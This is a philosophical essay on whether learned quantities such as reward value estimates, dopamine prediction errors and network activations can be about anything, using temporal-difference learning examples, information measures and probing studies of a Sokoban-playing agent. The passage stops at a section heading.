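# Whether graded internal states in learning systems can have intentional content

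## What it means for a state to be about something, and to feel like something

Intentionality is the philosophers' word for aboutness, which a belief about rain or a desire for a cold beer has and a puddle lacks. Phenomenal character is what it is like for someone to be in a state, such as the way a burn hurts or a trumpet sounds. Philosophers developed both ideas to describe human minds, and it is much less settled whether either fits the internal quantities that animals and machines adjust as they learn.

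Suppose a learner stores a number for a cue, such as a light, and the number rises after a reward has followed the light several times. Three observers agree on how the number behaves. The first calls it an estimate and thinks it is about the reward. The second thinks it is not about anything, because rewards raised the number as rain raises the level of a pond, and the level of a pond is not about rain. The third wants to know whether the rise feels like anything to the learner, and suspects that the other two cannot settle their disagreement until they know.

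### Content, object and correctness

The term "intentionality" comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains it with the image of a bow aimed at a target. Intending to do something is only one case of intentionality, which hopes, fears and beliefs also have. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the connection with ordinary intention peripheral.

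Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). To separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics, he claimed that "every mental phenomenon includes something as object within itself". When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love or desire, there is something we love or desire. He thought nothing physical is like this. The claim that all mental states and only mental states have intentionality is now usually called Brentano's thesis. It would settle the learner's case quickly, since the number could be about something only if it were a mental state. But the "only" half faces an obvious difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because sentences on paper are about things but are not mental.

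Brentano called the way an object belongs to a mental act "intentional inexistence", a phrase that has misled many readers. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that in 1874 Brentano meant existence *in* the act, not non-existence. Brentano then held that every science, including physics, studies only appearances. On this view, a sound exists in the hearing of it, and thoughts about Pegasus raise no special problem. His students objected that the things people think about are mostly not in their minds. One of them, Edmund Husserl, held that the object of seeing a box is the box itself, which is still there when the viewer looks away. Brentano had given up his earlier view by 1911.

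The *intentional object* of a state is the thing the state is about. Its *intentional content* is what the state represents, and this fixes the conditions under which the state is correct or satisfied. If someone believes that the shop on the corner is open, the object is the shop, the content is that the shop is open, and the belief is correct if the shop is open. A person can also hope or fear that the shop is open, which is a different attitude with the same content. The American philosopher John Searle used the term "conditions of satisfaction" for all such cases. It covers the conditions under which a belief is true, a perception is accurate, or a person has carried out an intention.

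The content of the learner's number might be that a reward of a certain size will follow the light. The number would then be too high if smaller rewards followed. If the number has no content, calling it "too high" can only mean that somebody would have preferred a lower one.

Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish content from object. In *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, Bourget and Mendelovici decline to draw the distinction at the outset because ordinary reflection on a thought does not reveal two separate ingredients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002), "content" becomes a contentious term once we ask what makes two contents the same. The distinction is still useful because two features of aboutness are hard to describe without it.

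### Two marks of aboutness

First, a state can be about something that does not exist. Brentano explained why this is odd in a 1911 appendix. If one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, and if one event causes another, both must occur. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. The explorer Ponce de León, for example, searched for the fountain of youth, which did not exist. For this reason, Brentano doubted that thinking of something is a relation, and he suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

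The learner can get into the same position. Suppose the rewards stop. The light comes on and the number is still high, but no reward arrives. If the number is about the reward to come, then it is about a reward that never exists. The number is high because of past rewards, not the missing one, so an account of its causes does not by itself explain how it could be about the missing reward.

A character in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue gives two reasons to think that a state can be about something even if its object does not exist. A person who thinks about Santa Claus does not have an empty mind, and thinking that Santa Claus is jolly differs from thinking that Pegasus is jolly, although neither exists. Both thoughts therefore have content, and their contents differ. Philosophers have long disagreed about what to say about the objects of such thoughts. Alexius Meinong, another of Brentano's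 students, accepted objects that have properties but do not exist. Bertrand Russell rejected such objects and analysed the thoughts as general claims, so that to think truly that Pegasus does not exist is to think that there is no unique winged horse. Most analytic philosophers have sided with Russell. One can use the phrase "intentional object" without taking a side, so long as it records what a state is about and does not imply that there is such an object.

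The second mark is that a state can be about a thing under one description and not under another. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are the same planet. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ava can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, and not be irrational, because she thinks the names belong to different planets. Whether you have kicked someone, by contrast, does not depend on how that person is described. Lionel Jospin was the French prime minister in 2001, so anyone who kicked him that year kicked the French prime minister, whether or not they knew it.

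Gottlob Frege explained this by distinguishing a name's sense from its reference. The reference is the planet, and the sense is the way the name presents it. Ava's two ways of thinking have one reference and two senses. Two states can therefore be about the same thing but differ in content, because they represent it in different ways. A drop of juice is sweet, wet, and what the experimenter calls a reward, and a person can think of it in any one of these ways and overlook the others. It is far from clear that a single stored number can present the juice in one way and not another.

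Neither mark is a strict test. Roderick Chisholm tried in 1957 to turn both into criteria for the sentences that report mental states, but there are exceptions. Some mental states lack the marks. Nobody can know that Cicero denounced Catiline unless he did, and anyone who saw the writer Romain Gary also saw Émile Ajar, since Ajar was Gary's pen name. Some things that are not mental, on the other hand, have a weak form of the second mark. A compass needle carries information about where the North Pole is but not about where polar bears live, even though they live there, because no law of nature keeps them there. The marks are better treated as symptoms than as a definition, and a weak form of one is not enough to make a simple device comparable to a belief.

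### What it is like

A state has phenomenal character if there is something it is like for its subject to be in it. PhilPapers' *Intentionality and Consciousness* gives the example of a day at the beach, with the deep blue of the Pacific, the warm water over the feet, and the smell of the breeze. When a person falls from a branch, the feeling of falling is an experience, but the fall itself is not. Someone who dreams of falling has a similar feeling without falling. A leaf also falls, but presumably there is nothing it is like for the leaf.

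The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another contrast that bears more directly on learning systems. People who are awake can often feel where their limbs are. In dreamless sleep they still sense the position of their limbs and adjust it, though we may suppose they feel nothing. If that is right, a state can respond to a condition and guide behaviour without any phenomenal character.

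The word "conscious" is ambiguous, because people use it both for states that feel like something and for information that a creature can use. The philosopher Ned Block separated the two uses. A state is *access conscious* if its content is available for reasoning and for controlling action and speech. It is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. Block argues that neither concept includes the other. Some critics think that a good theory of access would also explain what phenomenal consciousness is, and others doubt that there is a separate phenomenal notion at all. On Block's usage, even if a number guides a learner's choices, that does not show that having that number feels like anything to the learner.

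The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes as dominant, until fairly recently, the view that intentional states and phenomenal states form separate and independent categories. Beliefs and desires were classed as intentional. A person continues to believe that grass is green even when not thinking about it, and we identify that belief by its content, not by a feeling. Itches were classed as phenomenal, and many people would put moods with them. We identify an itch by how it feels, and it is hard to see what would make it true or false. A depressed person may be unable to name anything that the depression is about. Richard Rorty concluded that pains and beliefs have nothing in common except that people refuse to call them physical.

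Much of mental life both feels like something and is about something. When a person sees a red pen on a table, it looks a certain way to them, and their experience also represents a pen as lying on a table, which may be false. Brentano never accepted a division between the two, since he took every mental act to be both conscious and directed at an object. Sensations may be a problem for his view, because Tănăsescu argues that they are not directed at objects on Brentano's own account.

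The learner's number is hard to classify for a different reason. It resembles both a belief and a mood, though neither resemblance proves much. Events seem able to correct it, as they can correct a belief, but it also rises and falls like a mood, and no obvious sentence gives its content.

### The thermometer and the belief

When a mercury thermometer reads twenty degrees, the height of the column is the *vehicle*, the physical state that carries the content. The content is that the room is at twenty degrees. A person's belief that the room is at twenty degrees has the same content but a very different vehicle, presumably some state of the brain. The difference is easy to miss in everyday speech because "belief" can mean either the state a person is in or what the person believes.

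Facts about a vehicle do not carry over to its content. A thermometer's column has a height in centimetres, but the temperature it represents does not. A vehicle can vary smoothly when its content does not, as when a needle moves gradually across a dial with a single mark for "too hot". In a computer, the same pattern of stored bits can represent a price in one program and a temperature in another. The rise in the learner's number is a fact about a vehicle, and it is the only fact the observers share.

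The thermometer's content also depends on people. Mercury expands in the heat whether or not anyone is looking, but that does not single out temperature as what the column represents. If temperature and atmospheric pressure rose and fell together as a matter of law, the height of the column would carry information about both. The column represents temperature because people made the instrument to measure temperature, marked it in degrees and read it that way. Its content is *derived* because it depends on those people's intentions and thoughts, which already have content. *Original* content does not depend on other content in this way. A belief about the temperature of the room seems to be about the room without anyone having to read it, so philosophers such as Searle and Jerry Fodor treat minds as the source of the content that words and instruments have.

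Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp distinction between original and derived intentionality. He argues that natural selection produced human minds, so their supposedly original intentionality is itself a product of something else. This seriously challenges the idea that content has to begin in minds. But natural selection has no thoughts, so even if it shaped a belief's content, it did not give the belief that content by thinking, as a person does with a thermometer.

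This distinction matters for an artificial learner because a programmer may have named one of its variables "expected reward", which gives the variable derived content. Renaming it "x" would change nothing about how the system learns or acts. The dispute is about whether the variable would still have any content after the renaming. Nobody labels the quantities in an animal's brain, so if a similar quantity there is about anything, its content must come from something other than a label.

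### Three positions and three questions

Philosophers who accept both aboutness and experience disagree about how the two are related. *Intentionalism*, also called representationalism, is the view that phenomenal character is, or is fixed by, a kind of intentional content. *Phenomenal intentionality theory* is the view that phenomenal experience constitutes some content and at least partly grounds the rest. *Separatism* is the view that intentional content and phenomenal character are independent.

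The argument about the learner's number runs together three questions.

1. Does the state have content at all, so that it can be correct or incorrect?
2. If it does, what is its object?
3. Does experience make any difference to the answers?

We can be confident that a learner's number is about something without knowing what it is about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what makes a thought about horses a thought about horses and not about sheep, and the same question applies to the number. It might be about the next reward, the average reward, the light or the learner's own condition. Failure to choose among these is sometimes a reason to deny that the number is about anything.

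The answer to the third question affects the order in which the others can be answered. A separatist can decide whether the number has content, and what it is about, without knowing whether the learner feels anything. But a defender of phenomenal intentionality theory has to find the experience that the content depends on, in the learner or in someone else, before granting that the number is about anything.

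## How learning sets a graded internal state

The learner that stores a number for a light needs only one rule. Each time the light comes on, a drop of juice either follows or does not. Call the stored number V, the learner's *value estimate*. Let r be 1 when the juice comes and 0 when it does not. After each trial the learner changes V by this rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. The difference in the brackets is the *prediction error*. The learning rate α (alpha) is a fraction that sets how far V moves towards the latest reward. Engineers use "estimate" and "error" as labels, and this usage does not settle whether V has intentional content.

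Suppose V starts at 0 and α is 0.5, so V moves halfway to each new reward. The juice comes on every trial except the third.

| Trial | V before | Reward r | Error r − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.6875 |

A dispenser releases the juice with probability 0.8 on every trial, whatever the learner does. The learner has access to that probability only through the juice. The higher V is, the more readily the learner approaches the light.

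### What the number keeps of the past

The rule can also take the form V ← (1 − α)V + αr. Each trial halves whatever was there before and adds half of the new reward. After four trials the latest reward therefore has a weight of a half, the one before it a quarter, and so on back:

0.5·1 + 0.25·0 + 0.125·1 + 0.0625·1 = 0.6875

The remaining weight of 0.0625 falls on the starting value. If V had started at 1, it would now be 0.75. V also depends on the order of the outcomes, although their plain average is 0.75 in any order. If the juice had failed on the first trial instead of the third, V would be 0.875, and if it had failed on the last, V would be 0.4375.

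With these settings, V preserves the whole sequence of rewards. In binary, 0.6875 is 0.1011, and the digits after the point are the four rewards in reverse order. But the learner doesn't use the individual digits, since its update rule and its tendency to approach both use only the size of V.

V is also 0.1125 below the true chance of 0.8, and more trials would not close the gap permanently. Because α stays at 0.5, V keeps changing substantially after each reward or omission. In the long run it averages 0.8 but is typically about 0.23 away from it. An α of 0.1 would reduce that distance to about 0.09, but V would then respond more slowly if somebody reset the dispenser. A learner that reduced α over the trials could settle on 0.8, but it would then respond even more slowly to a change.

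Experiments on animals suggest that errors of this kind drive learning, rather than the mere pairing of a cue with a reward. If food regularly follows a light, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If a sound is then added to the light and food still follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this effect blocking. The rule explains it if the rat adds up the values of all the cues present. The light already predicts the food, so the error is near zero and the sound's value hardly changes.

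### Learning from one estimate to the next

A cue often comes well before the reward, with other events in between. *Temporal-difference learning* handles such cases by letting a later estimate correct an earlier one. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, borrows an example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday the figure drops to 60%. One way to learn is to wait for Saturday and then correct Monday's forecast. A temporal-difference learner lowers Monday's forecast on Tuesday. The error is now:

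δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner has just left and s′ ("s prime") is the one it has entered. V(s) and V(s′) are its value estimates for the two, and r is the reward it receives in moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a drop of juice one step further off counts as 0.9 of a drop, and a drop two steps further off counts as 0.81. The learner then adds αδ to V(s). If nothing follows the juice, V(s′) is 0 and δ is r − V, as before.

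Suppose that a pause now separates the light from the juice, the juice always comes, γ is 1, and α is 0.5. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so the value of the situation before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
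| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first trial, only the juice produces an error, which raises the value of the pause. On the second, the learner enters a pause that now has some value, and this raises the value of the light. On the third, the light also produces a positive error. The errors on each trial add up to 1, so the error moves back to the earliest reliable cue rather than disappearing. If the juice does not arrive after long training, the error when it was due is −1.

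In this scheme V now estimates the discounted sum of all future rewards rather than a single reward, so a situation can have a high value without being rewarding. Haas gives the example of grinding coffee, which is hardly worthwhile in itself but has a high expected value because it leads to a cup of coffee. The source of r is harder to explain. A machine's designer decides what counts as reward, but an animal receives the taste of an apple, which is a sensation like any other until something in the animal treats it as a reward. Whether that something is pleasure is a separate question.

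### Estimates, errors and hidden activations

Many artificial learners are neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass numbers forward. Each unit's *activation* is a number that depends on its inputs and on the strengths, or weights, of its connections. The layers between input and output are called hidden. A network that learns from reward has at least three sorts of graded state.

| State | What sets it | What reads it | What it changes |
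|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | Past errors, scaled by the learning rate | The calculation of the next error; often the choice of action | The size of the next error; what the learner does |
| Prediction error | The present reward and two value estimates | The update rule | Value estimates or the weights behind them, and so later behaviour |
| Hidden activation | The current input and the weights | Units in later layers | Later activations and, through them, the output |

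The states also differ in how long they last. The single-cue learner keeps V from one trial to the next. An error is no longer needed after the update, and in a simple feedforward network the next input overwrites the hidden activations. The network keeps its weights and uses them to compute a new value estimate each time the light appears. One unit's activation can be that estimate if the error calculation and the choice of action use it as one.

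Hidden units raise a further difficulty because a typical training procedure does not specify what a particular hidden unit should respond to, whereas the rule for V explicitly includes reward. Training adjusts the weights to improve the output, and a unit may end up varying with brightness, with the chance of juice, or with a mixture that has no name.

### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Brains seem to have a quantity much like δ. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared the temporal-difference error with earlier recordings from single neurons in alert monkeys. These midbrain neurons release dopamine into regions that help control motivation and action. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey had to touch a lever, and a drop of juice followed.

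Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light instead of the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light and with no other stimulus in between. These are the errors of 1, 0 and −1 in the worked case. Between 55 and 80% of the neurons showed each response. Apple and juice produced similar bursts, but puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not.

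The dip is the most informative of these results, because a neuron that only reacted to juice would do nothing when no juice came. To reproduce the dip, Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate weight for each moment after the light, though they admitted that virtually nothing was known about how brains keep track of such intervals. When experimenters delivered the juice half a second early, the burst came back, but no dip followed at the usual time. The simplest model wrongly produces a dip then, because the early juice leaves the weight for the usual moment in place.

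The recordings show that firing rises and falls much as δ does, but not that the firing is about an error. Schultz and colleagues remark that their description of the results "already incorporates the idea" that the activity encodes expectations.

Responses to cues also follow the mathematics fairly closely. According to the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, they grow with both the probability and the size of the reward, and do not distinguish probability from size when the expected value is the same. A cue for a sure drop and a cue for an even chance of two drops should produce about the same burst. The single-cue learner also loses this distinction, because a V of 0.6875 could come from frequent small drops or rarer large ones.

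More recent work has looked for a neural circuit that performs the subtraction in δ. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that certain neurons in the striatum, a region below the cortex, drive dopamine neurons in roughly the pattern γV(s′) − V(s). During long, steady stimulation, the dopamine response settled slightly below its baseline. This matches the formula, which gives a small negative number when V is constant and γ is below 1. Dopamine release in turn strengthened the striatal neurons' responses to the stimuli that had come just before it. If this is right, the brain contains a loop in which a quantity sets an error that then changes that quantity.

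### One signal or many

In the 1997 model, dopamine neurons broadcast a single number, a *scalar*, to all their targets. Schultz and colleagues recognized from the start that an animal learning from a scalar alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Later recordings have made it hard to defend the claim that all targets receive the same number.

One problem is that some dopamine neurons respond to the type of reward as well as the amount. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, recorded from rats while changing either the number of drops or their flavour. The neurons fired more to extra drops, as the standard account predicts, but they also fired more to a new flavour, which was meant to have the same value. *Reward Bases* describes a similar result in a monkey that preferred the largest amounts of juice and of banana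 to the other rewards. A single error signal should have been positive for the cues to both, but the neurons' responses to those cues varied widely. At least one neuron in the same data did follow overall value regardless of the type of reward.

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine neurons in mice also discount future rewards at different rates, as if each had its own γ, and that a neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another. Sousa (2024) proposed a form of temporal-difference learning to account for this variety. It learns the probability of rewards of different sizes at different delays, whereas the standard algorithm learns only an average.

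Dopamine signals also differ by brain region. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, measured dopamine release in several regions at once. Release depended more on prediction error in the striatum and more on stimulus intensity in the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. The simple model can fail even within the striatum. In the worked case, the response to a predicted reward shrinks and the response to the cue grows as parts of one process, but *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that in mice the reward response shrank within one session while the cue response took weeks to grow.

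Defenders of the error account still hold it. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* accepts the diversity but argues that the error signal keeps its role. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on experiments with changing links between cues and rewards, concludes that the responses do follow temporal-difference errors if the errors are calculated from the situation the animal believes it is in. That is a reasonable defence of the error signal, but it does not show that an animal has a single number corresponding to V. The animal probably has several such quantities, which differ in time scale, in the kind of reward and in what they affect.

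### Five candidates for what 0.6875 is about

The single-cue learner is a good test because it has none of that richness. We know every step that brought its number to 0.6875, but people can still disagree about what the number is about.

V could be about past rewards. It is an exact function of those rewards and its starting value, and 0.6875 is correct as a summary that weights them as that function does.

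The name "value estimate" suggests that V is about future reward. So does the way the learner uses V, since a readiness to approach is useful only for what is still to come. But "future reward" could mean at least two things. If it means the next reward, which will be 1 or 0, V's value of 0.6875 matches neither. If it means the chance of reward, which is 0.8, then 0.6875 is somewhat low.

A third possibility is that V is about the cue. The learner stores V for the light and retrieves it when the light appears, so V might represent the light as good to a certain degree. Schultz and colleagues describe animals as assigning value to a stimulus, and they point out that this value depends on the animal's internal state and history and is not a fixed property of the stimulus.

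Alternatively, V might be an instruction to approach with a certain readiness, and not describe anything. Some learners store such numbers, called action preferences, and choose by the differences between them, so adding 1,000 to every preference doesn't change their behaviour. Adding 1,000 to V would produce an error of about −1,000 on the next trial, so V is tied to the scale of reward, unlike preferences. But V does govern approach, and the idea that it is an instruction has some scientific backing in animals. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) models conditioning as learning a policy, a way of acting, rather than values.

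The last possibility is that V represents nothing. The four trials involved a few additions and multiplications and a tendency to move towards a light. Someone who knows the rule can predict everything the learner will do after each reward without deciding what V represents.

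## From tracking a condition to having the job of tracking it

An obvious reason to think a value estimate is about reward is that the two rise and fall together. An internal state *tracks* a condition when the two reliably covary in this way, and *informational theories* try to explain content in terms of tracking.

### Measuring what a state tracks

Suppose that reward comes on half of all trials, and that an internal state is high on half of them and low on the rest. Reward follows a high state in 80% of cases and a low state in 20%. An observer who has not looked at the state is as unsure about the reward as about a fair coin toss, which is one *bit* of uncertainty. Once the observer has looked, the remaining uncertainty is:

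−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

The difference, about 0.28 bits, is the *mutual information* between the state and the reward. It would be 1 bit if the state were high exactly when reward followed, and 0 bits if the state were unrelated to reward.

This figure leaves out much of what we mean by "about". It would be the same if reward followed low states in 80% of cases and high states in 20%, so it doesn't show whether a high state means that reward is coming or that it is not. It is also symmetrical, so the reward carries 0.28 bits about the state, but we wouldn't say that a drop of juice is about the learner's internal state.

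The single-cue learner can produce the same figure. Suppose a coin toss sets the dispenser's chance of juice at either 0.8 or 0.2, where it stays. V starts at 0 and moves halfway to each reward, so it is at least 0.5 exactly when the latest trial brought juice. That happens on 80% of trials at the higher setting and 20% at the lower one, so whether V is at least 0.5 carries 0.28 bits about the setting. It carries only about 0.1 bits about the next drop, since even someone who knew the setting could not foresee each drop.

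If the dispenser is always set to 0.8, V carries no information about the setting, because there is no uncertainty to reduce. It carries none about the next drop either, because the trials are independent. Yet the learner works the same way whether the setting varies or stays fixed. How much V tracks depends on the range of circumstances we measure it over, and it would be odd if what V represents depended on our choice of range.

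Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a stricter measure. A digital camera's chip matches the scene in front of it point by point, but the camera has learned nothing that will affect what it does later. To exclude such cases, they counted only the information that internal states share with the environment *beyond* what the sensors already supply:

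R = H(E : M | S)

E stands for the states of the environment, M for the agent's internal states and S for its sensor states. The colon marks shared information, and the bar means "given". The camera scores zero because its sensors completely determine its internal states. The single-cue learner scores higher because the light looks the same at either setting of the dispenser, so all the information V carries about the setting counts towards R.

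The experiment used simulated agents on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid. Blocks fell diagonally, and each agent had to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. Each agent had four upward-looking sensors with a blind spot in the middle, so many sensor readings fitted both a small block and a large one. To succeed, an agent had to compare readings from at least two moments. Marstaller and colleagues evolved some agents controlled by neural networks and others controlled by networks of logic gates that they called Markov brains. They did 200 runs with each kind of controller, and each run lasted 10,000 generations.

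R and performance both rose over the generations in Markov brains and neural networks. Eighteen of the 200 runs with Markov brains reached a perfect score, while the best neural network made 77 correct decisions out of 80. Markov brain runs that ended with a higher R also tended to end with better performance (a rank correlation of 0.55), but the neural networks showed no significant correlation (−0.10), so a high R does not guarantee success. Internal states also shared more information with the environment as it was two steps earlier than with the present one, which is a reason to be cautious about calling them models of the current scene.

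Marstaller and colleagues point out that internal states, unlike sensors, can misrepresent. R does not capture this, because it is an average over many trials and does not mark any single state as mistaken. R would also be positive for a diary that an agent kept but never consulted. The experimenters chose in advance which four features of the world to look for, such as the block's size and direction, so R could not have revealed any others.

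### Why tracking is not enough

Tracking is too common to be what makes a state about something. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and they do so without any cognitive system. If covariation were enough for content, smoke, shadows and puddles would all have it.

Correlation alone also leaves no room for error. Suppose the state is high and no reward follows. We would like to call this a mistake, but such trials are part of the correlation, which is why it is 80% and not 100%. One could equally say that the state tracks a looser condition, "reward or whatever else makes the state high", and has tracked it perfectly. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may not be.

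Fred Dretske faced this problem in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), which set out the best-known informational theory. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain. If reward follows a state in only 80% of cases, the state does not carry the information that reward is coming, and a state that did carry it could not be wrong. To make room for error, Dretske proposed that a state acquires its content during a period of learning, when circumstances are good enough for it to carry the information. Afterward the state keeps that content and can be wrong, because it can occur when the condition it represents is absent.

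*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* finds a difficulty for Dretske's project at this step. The step can go wrong with the single-cue learner, for example, because it never stops learning, so no trial marks the point after which an omission of juice would count as an error in V rather than as further training.

Errors become possible once we assume that the state is for something. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a brain area that responds both to faces and to things that merely look like faces. The area carries information about both. If we assume that the animal needs to tell faces apart from other things, then the area misrepresents a face-like object as a face when it responds to it. We can also consider only the information that a simple decoder could extract, and treat the best such decoder's mistakes as misrepresentations. Both methods rely on an assumption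 about usefulness that the correlation alone does not establish.

William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) raises an objection that applies even to states with a use. Many supposed representations in cognitive science are detectors, which respond to a condition and set off a further process. Ramsey compares them to the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round, but we call this a causal relay and do not say that the pin represents the pulling of the trigger. If a cell that responds to flies and triggers a snap of the tongue does nothing more than this, calling it a representation adds nothing to the causal explanation.

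The usual reply is that a system uses a representation in richer ways than it uses a relay. *Use and usability* sets a modest requirement of this kind, that information in one brain area must reach another part of the brain to play any part in behaviour or in explaining it. The firing pin easily meets that requirement, so the reply needs a stronger one. It might require that a state persist when the condition it tracks is absent, or that it combine with other states. V does both, because the learner keeps it between trials and subtracts it from each reward. Ramsey could answer that a relay with storage and arithmetic is still a relay. He did accept internal states as representations if they belong to an inner model whose structure matches part of the world and which the system uses in place of that part, but V is a single stored number and has hardly any structure to match.

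### Three conditions for a state in a network

These arguments would be easier to settle if we could test whether a state represents something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and devises a test for each. A pattern of activations in a network represents a property of the network's inputs if the following conditions hold.

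- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding does not offer these as a definition. They are building blocks that different theories can put together in different ways.

To test for information, a researcher trains a *probe*, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on inputs that were not in its training data, the activations carry the information, but this does not show that the network itself extracts it. To test for use, the researcher alters the activations so that probes become less certain about the property while other properties remain as readable as before. The network's output should then get worse in a way that fits the property.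 For example, a language model might have to choose a verb to follow "the man with the children". If the researcher removes the information that the subject is singular, the model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it instead gives "was" a high probability, the researcher has interfered with something else.

The test for misrepresentation starts with an error by the model. In one of Harding's invented cases, a model classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, this supports the claim that the original state misrepresented the word.

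*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representing something correctly or incorrectly explains nothing by itself. This may justify leaving the condition out of a test for representation, but it does not establish the much stronger claim that a state could have content and be incapable of error. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a task, which a general account should avoid.

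The test for misrepresentation depends on a task, and the single-cue learner's description doesn't specify one. V carries information about past rewards, and about the dispenser if its setting varies. The learner also uses V, since setting V to zero would make it slower to approach the light. But the test requires an output that improves when we correct the state. If we raise V from 0.6875 to 0.8, the learner will approach a little more readily, and nothing in its description makes this an improvement. Harding avoids the problem by stipulating the task. For a system that nobody is studying, something else would have to determine the task.

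### An agent that plans its moves

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder case for these conditions. It examines a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works. It learned from reward over 250 million moves.

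Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan with two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. An observer can establish these facts only after the agent has finished playing. The agent's memory has a block of 32 numbers for each square. Simple probes that read just that block predicted both facts far better than similar probes that read the board itself. The agent's memory therefore meets the information condition, and it appears to be laid out like the board.

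To test whether the agent used this information, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. They then added numbers from the probes to the agent's memory. These numbers stood for "never" along the short route and for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated this with numbers from untrained, random probes. The table gives the success rates for each of the network's three layers, over 200 levels of each type.

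| Layer | Agent takes the long path | Same, random probes | Box takes the long route | Same, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent uses these states, especially those for its own path. The evidence for the box routes is weaker in the first layer. The random probes also gave very uneven results. Some diverted the agent fairly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can do that. Still, adding the right numbers produced a complete and sensible alternative solution in most levels, which is hard to explain if the agent does not use those states to choose its route.

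Another experiment comes close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, although Bush and colleagues do not present it that way. They built 200 levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box straight onto the target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of these levels when it had to move at once, but it solved most of them when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, which gave it time to compute more. Changing its memory by adding numbers corresponding to a better move also enabled it to solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

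Whether the agent's original state was a mistake that the researchers corrected depends on what the state was about. The probes learned to predict what the agent *will do*. If the agent's memory contains "push the box onto the target", and it then pushes the box onto the target, the state accurately forecast a bad move. It was wrong only if it was about the move that *would solve the level*. The cases in which the agent had time to compute are clearer, because the agent often began with the bad push in its memory and replaced it before moving. The early state was then wrong even as a forecast of the agent's own behaviour.

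The Sokoban agent is also a better answer to Ramsey than a single detector. Its memory matches the layout of the board, and it plans routes in that memory before taking them, extending them forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. This is close to the kind of inner model he accepted. The match is imperfect, since the agent sometimes kept to its old route when the researchers removed a wall and opened a shorter one.

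### Functions from learning and from selection

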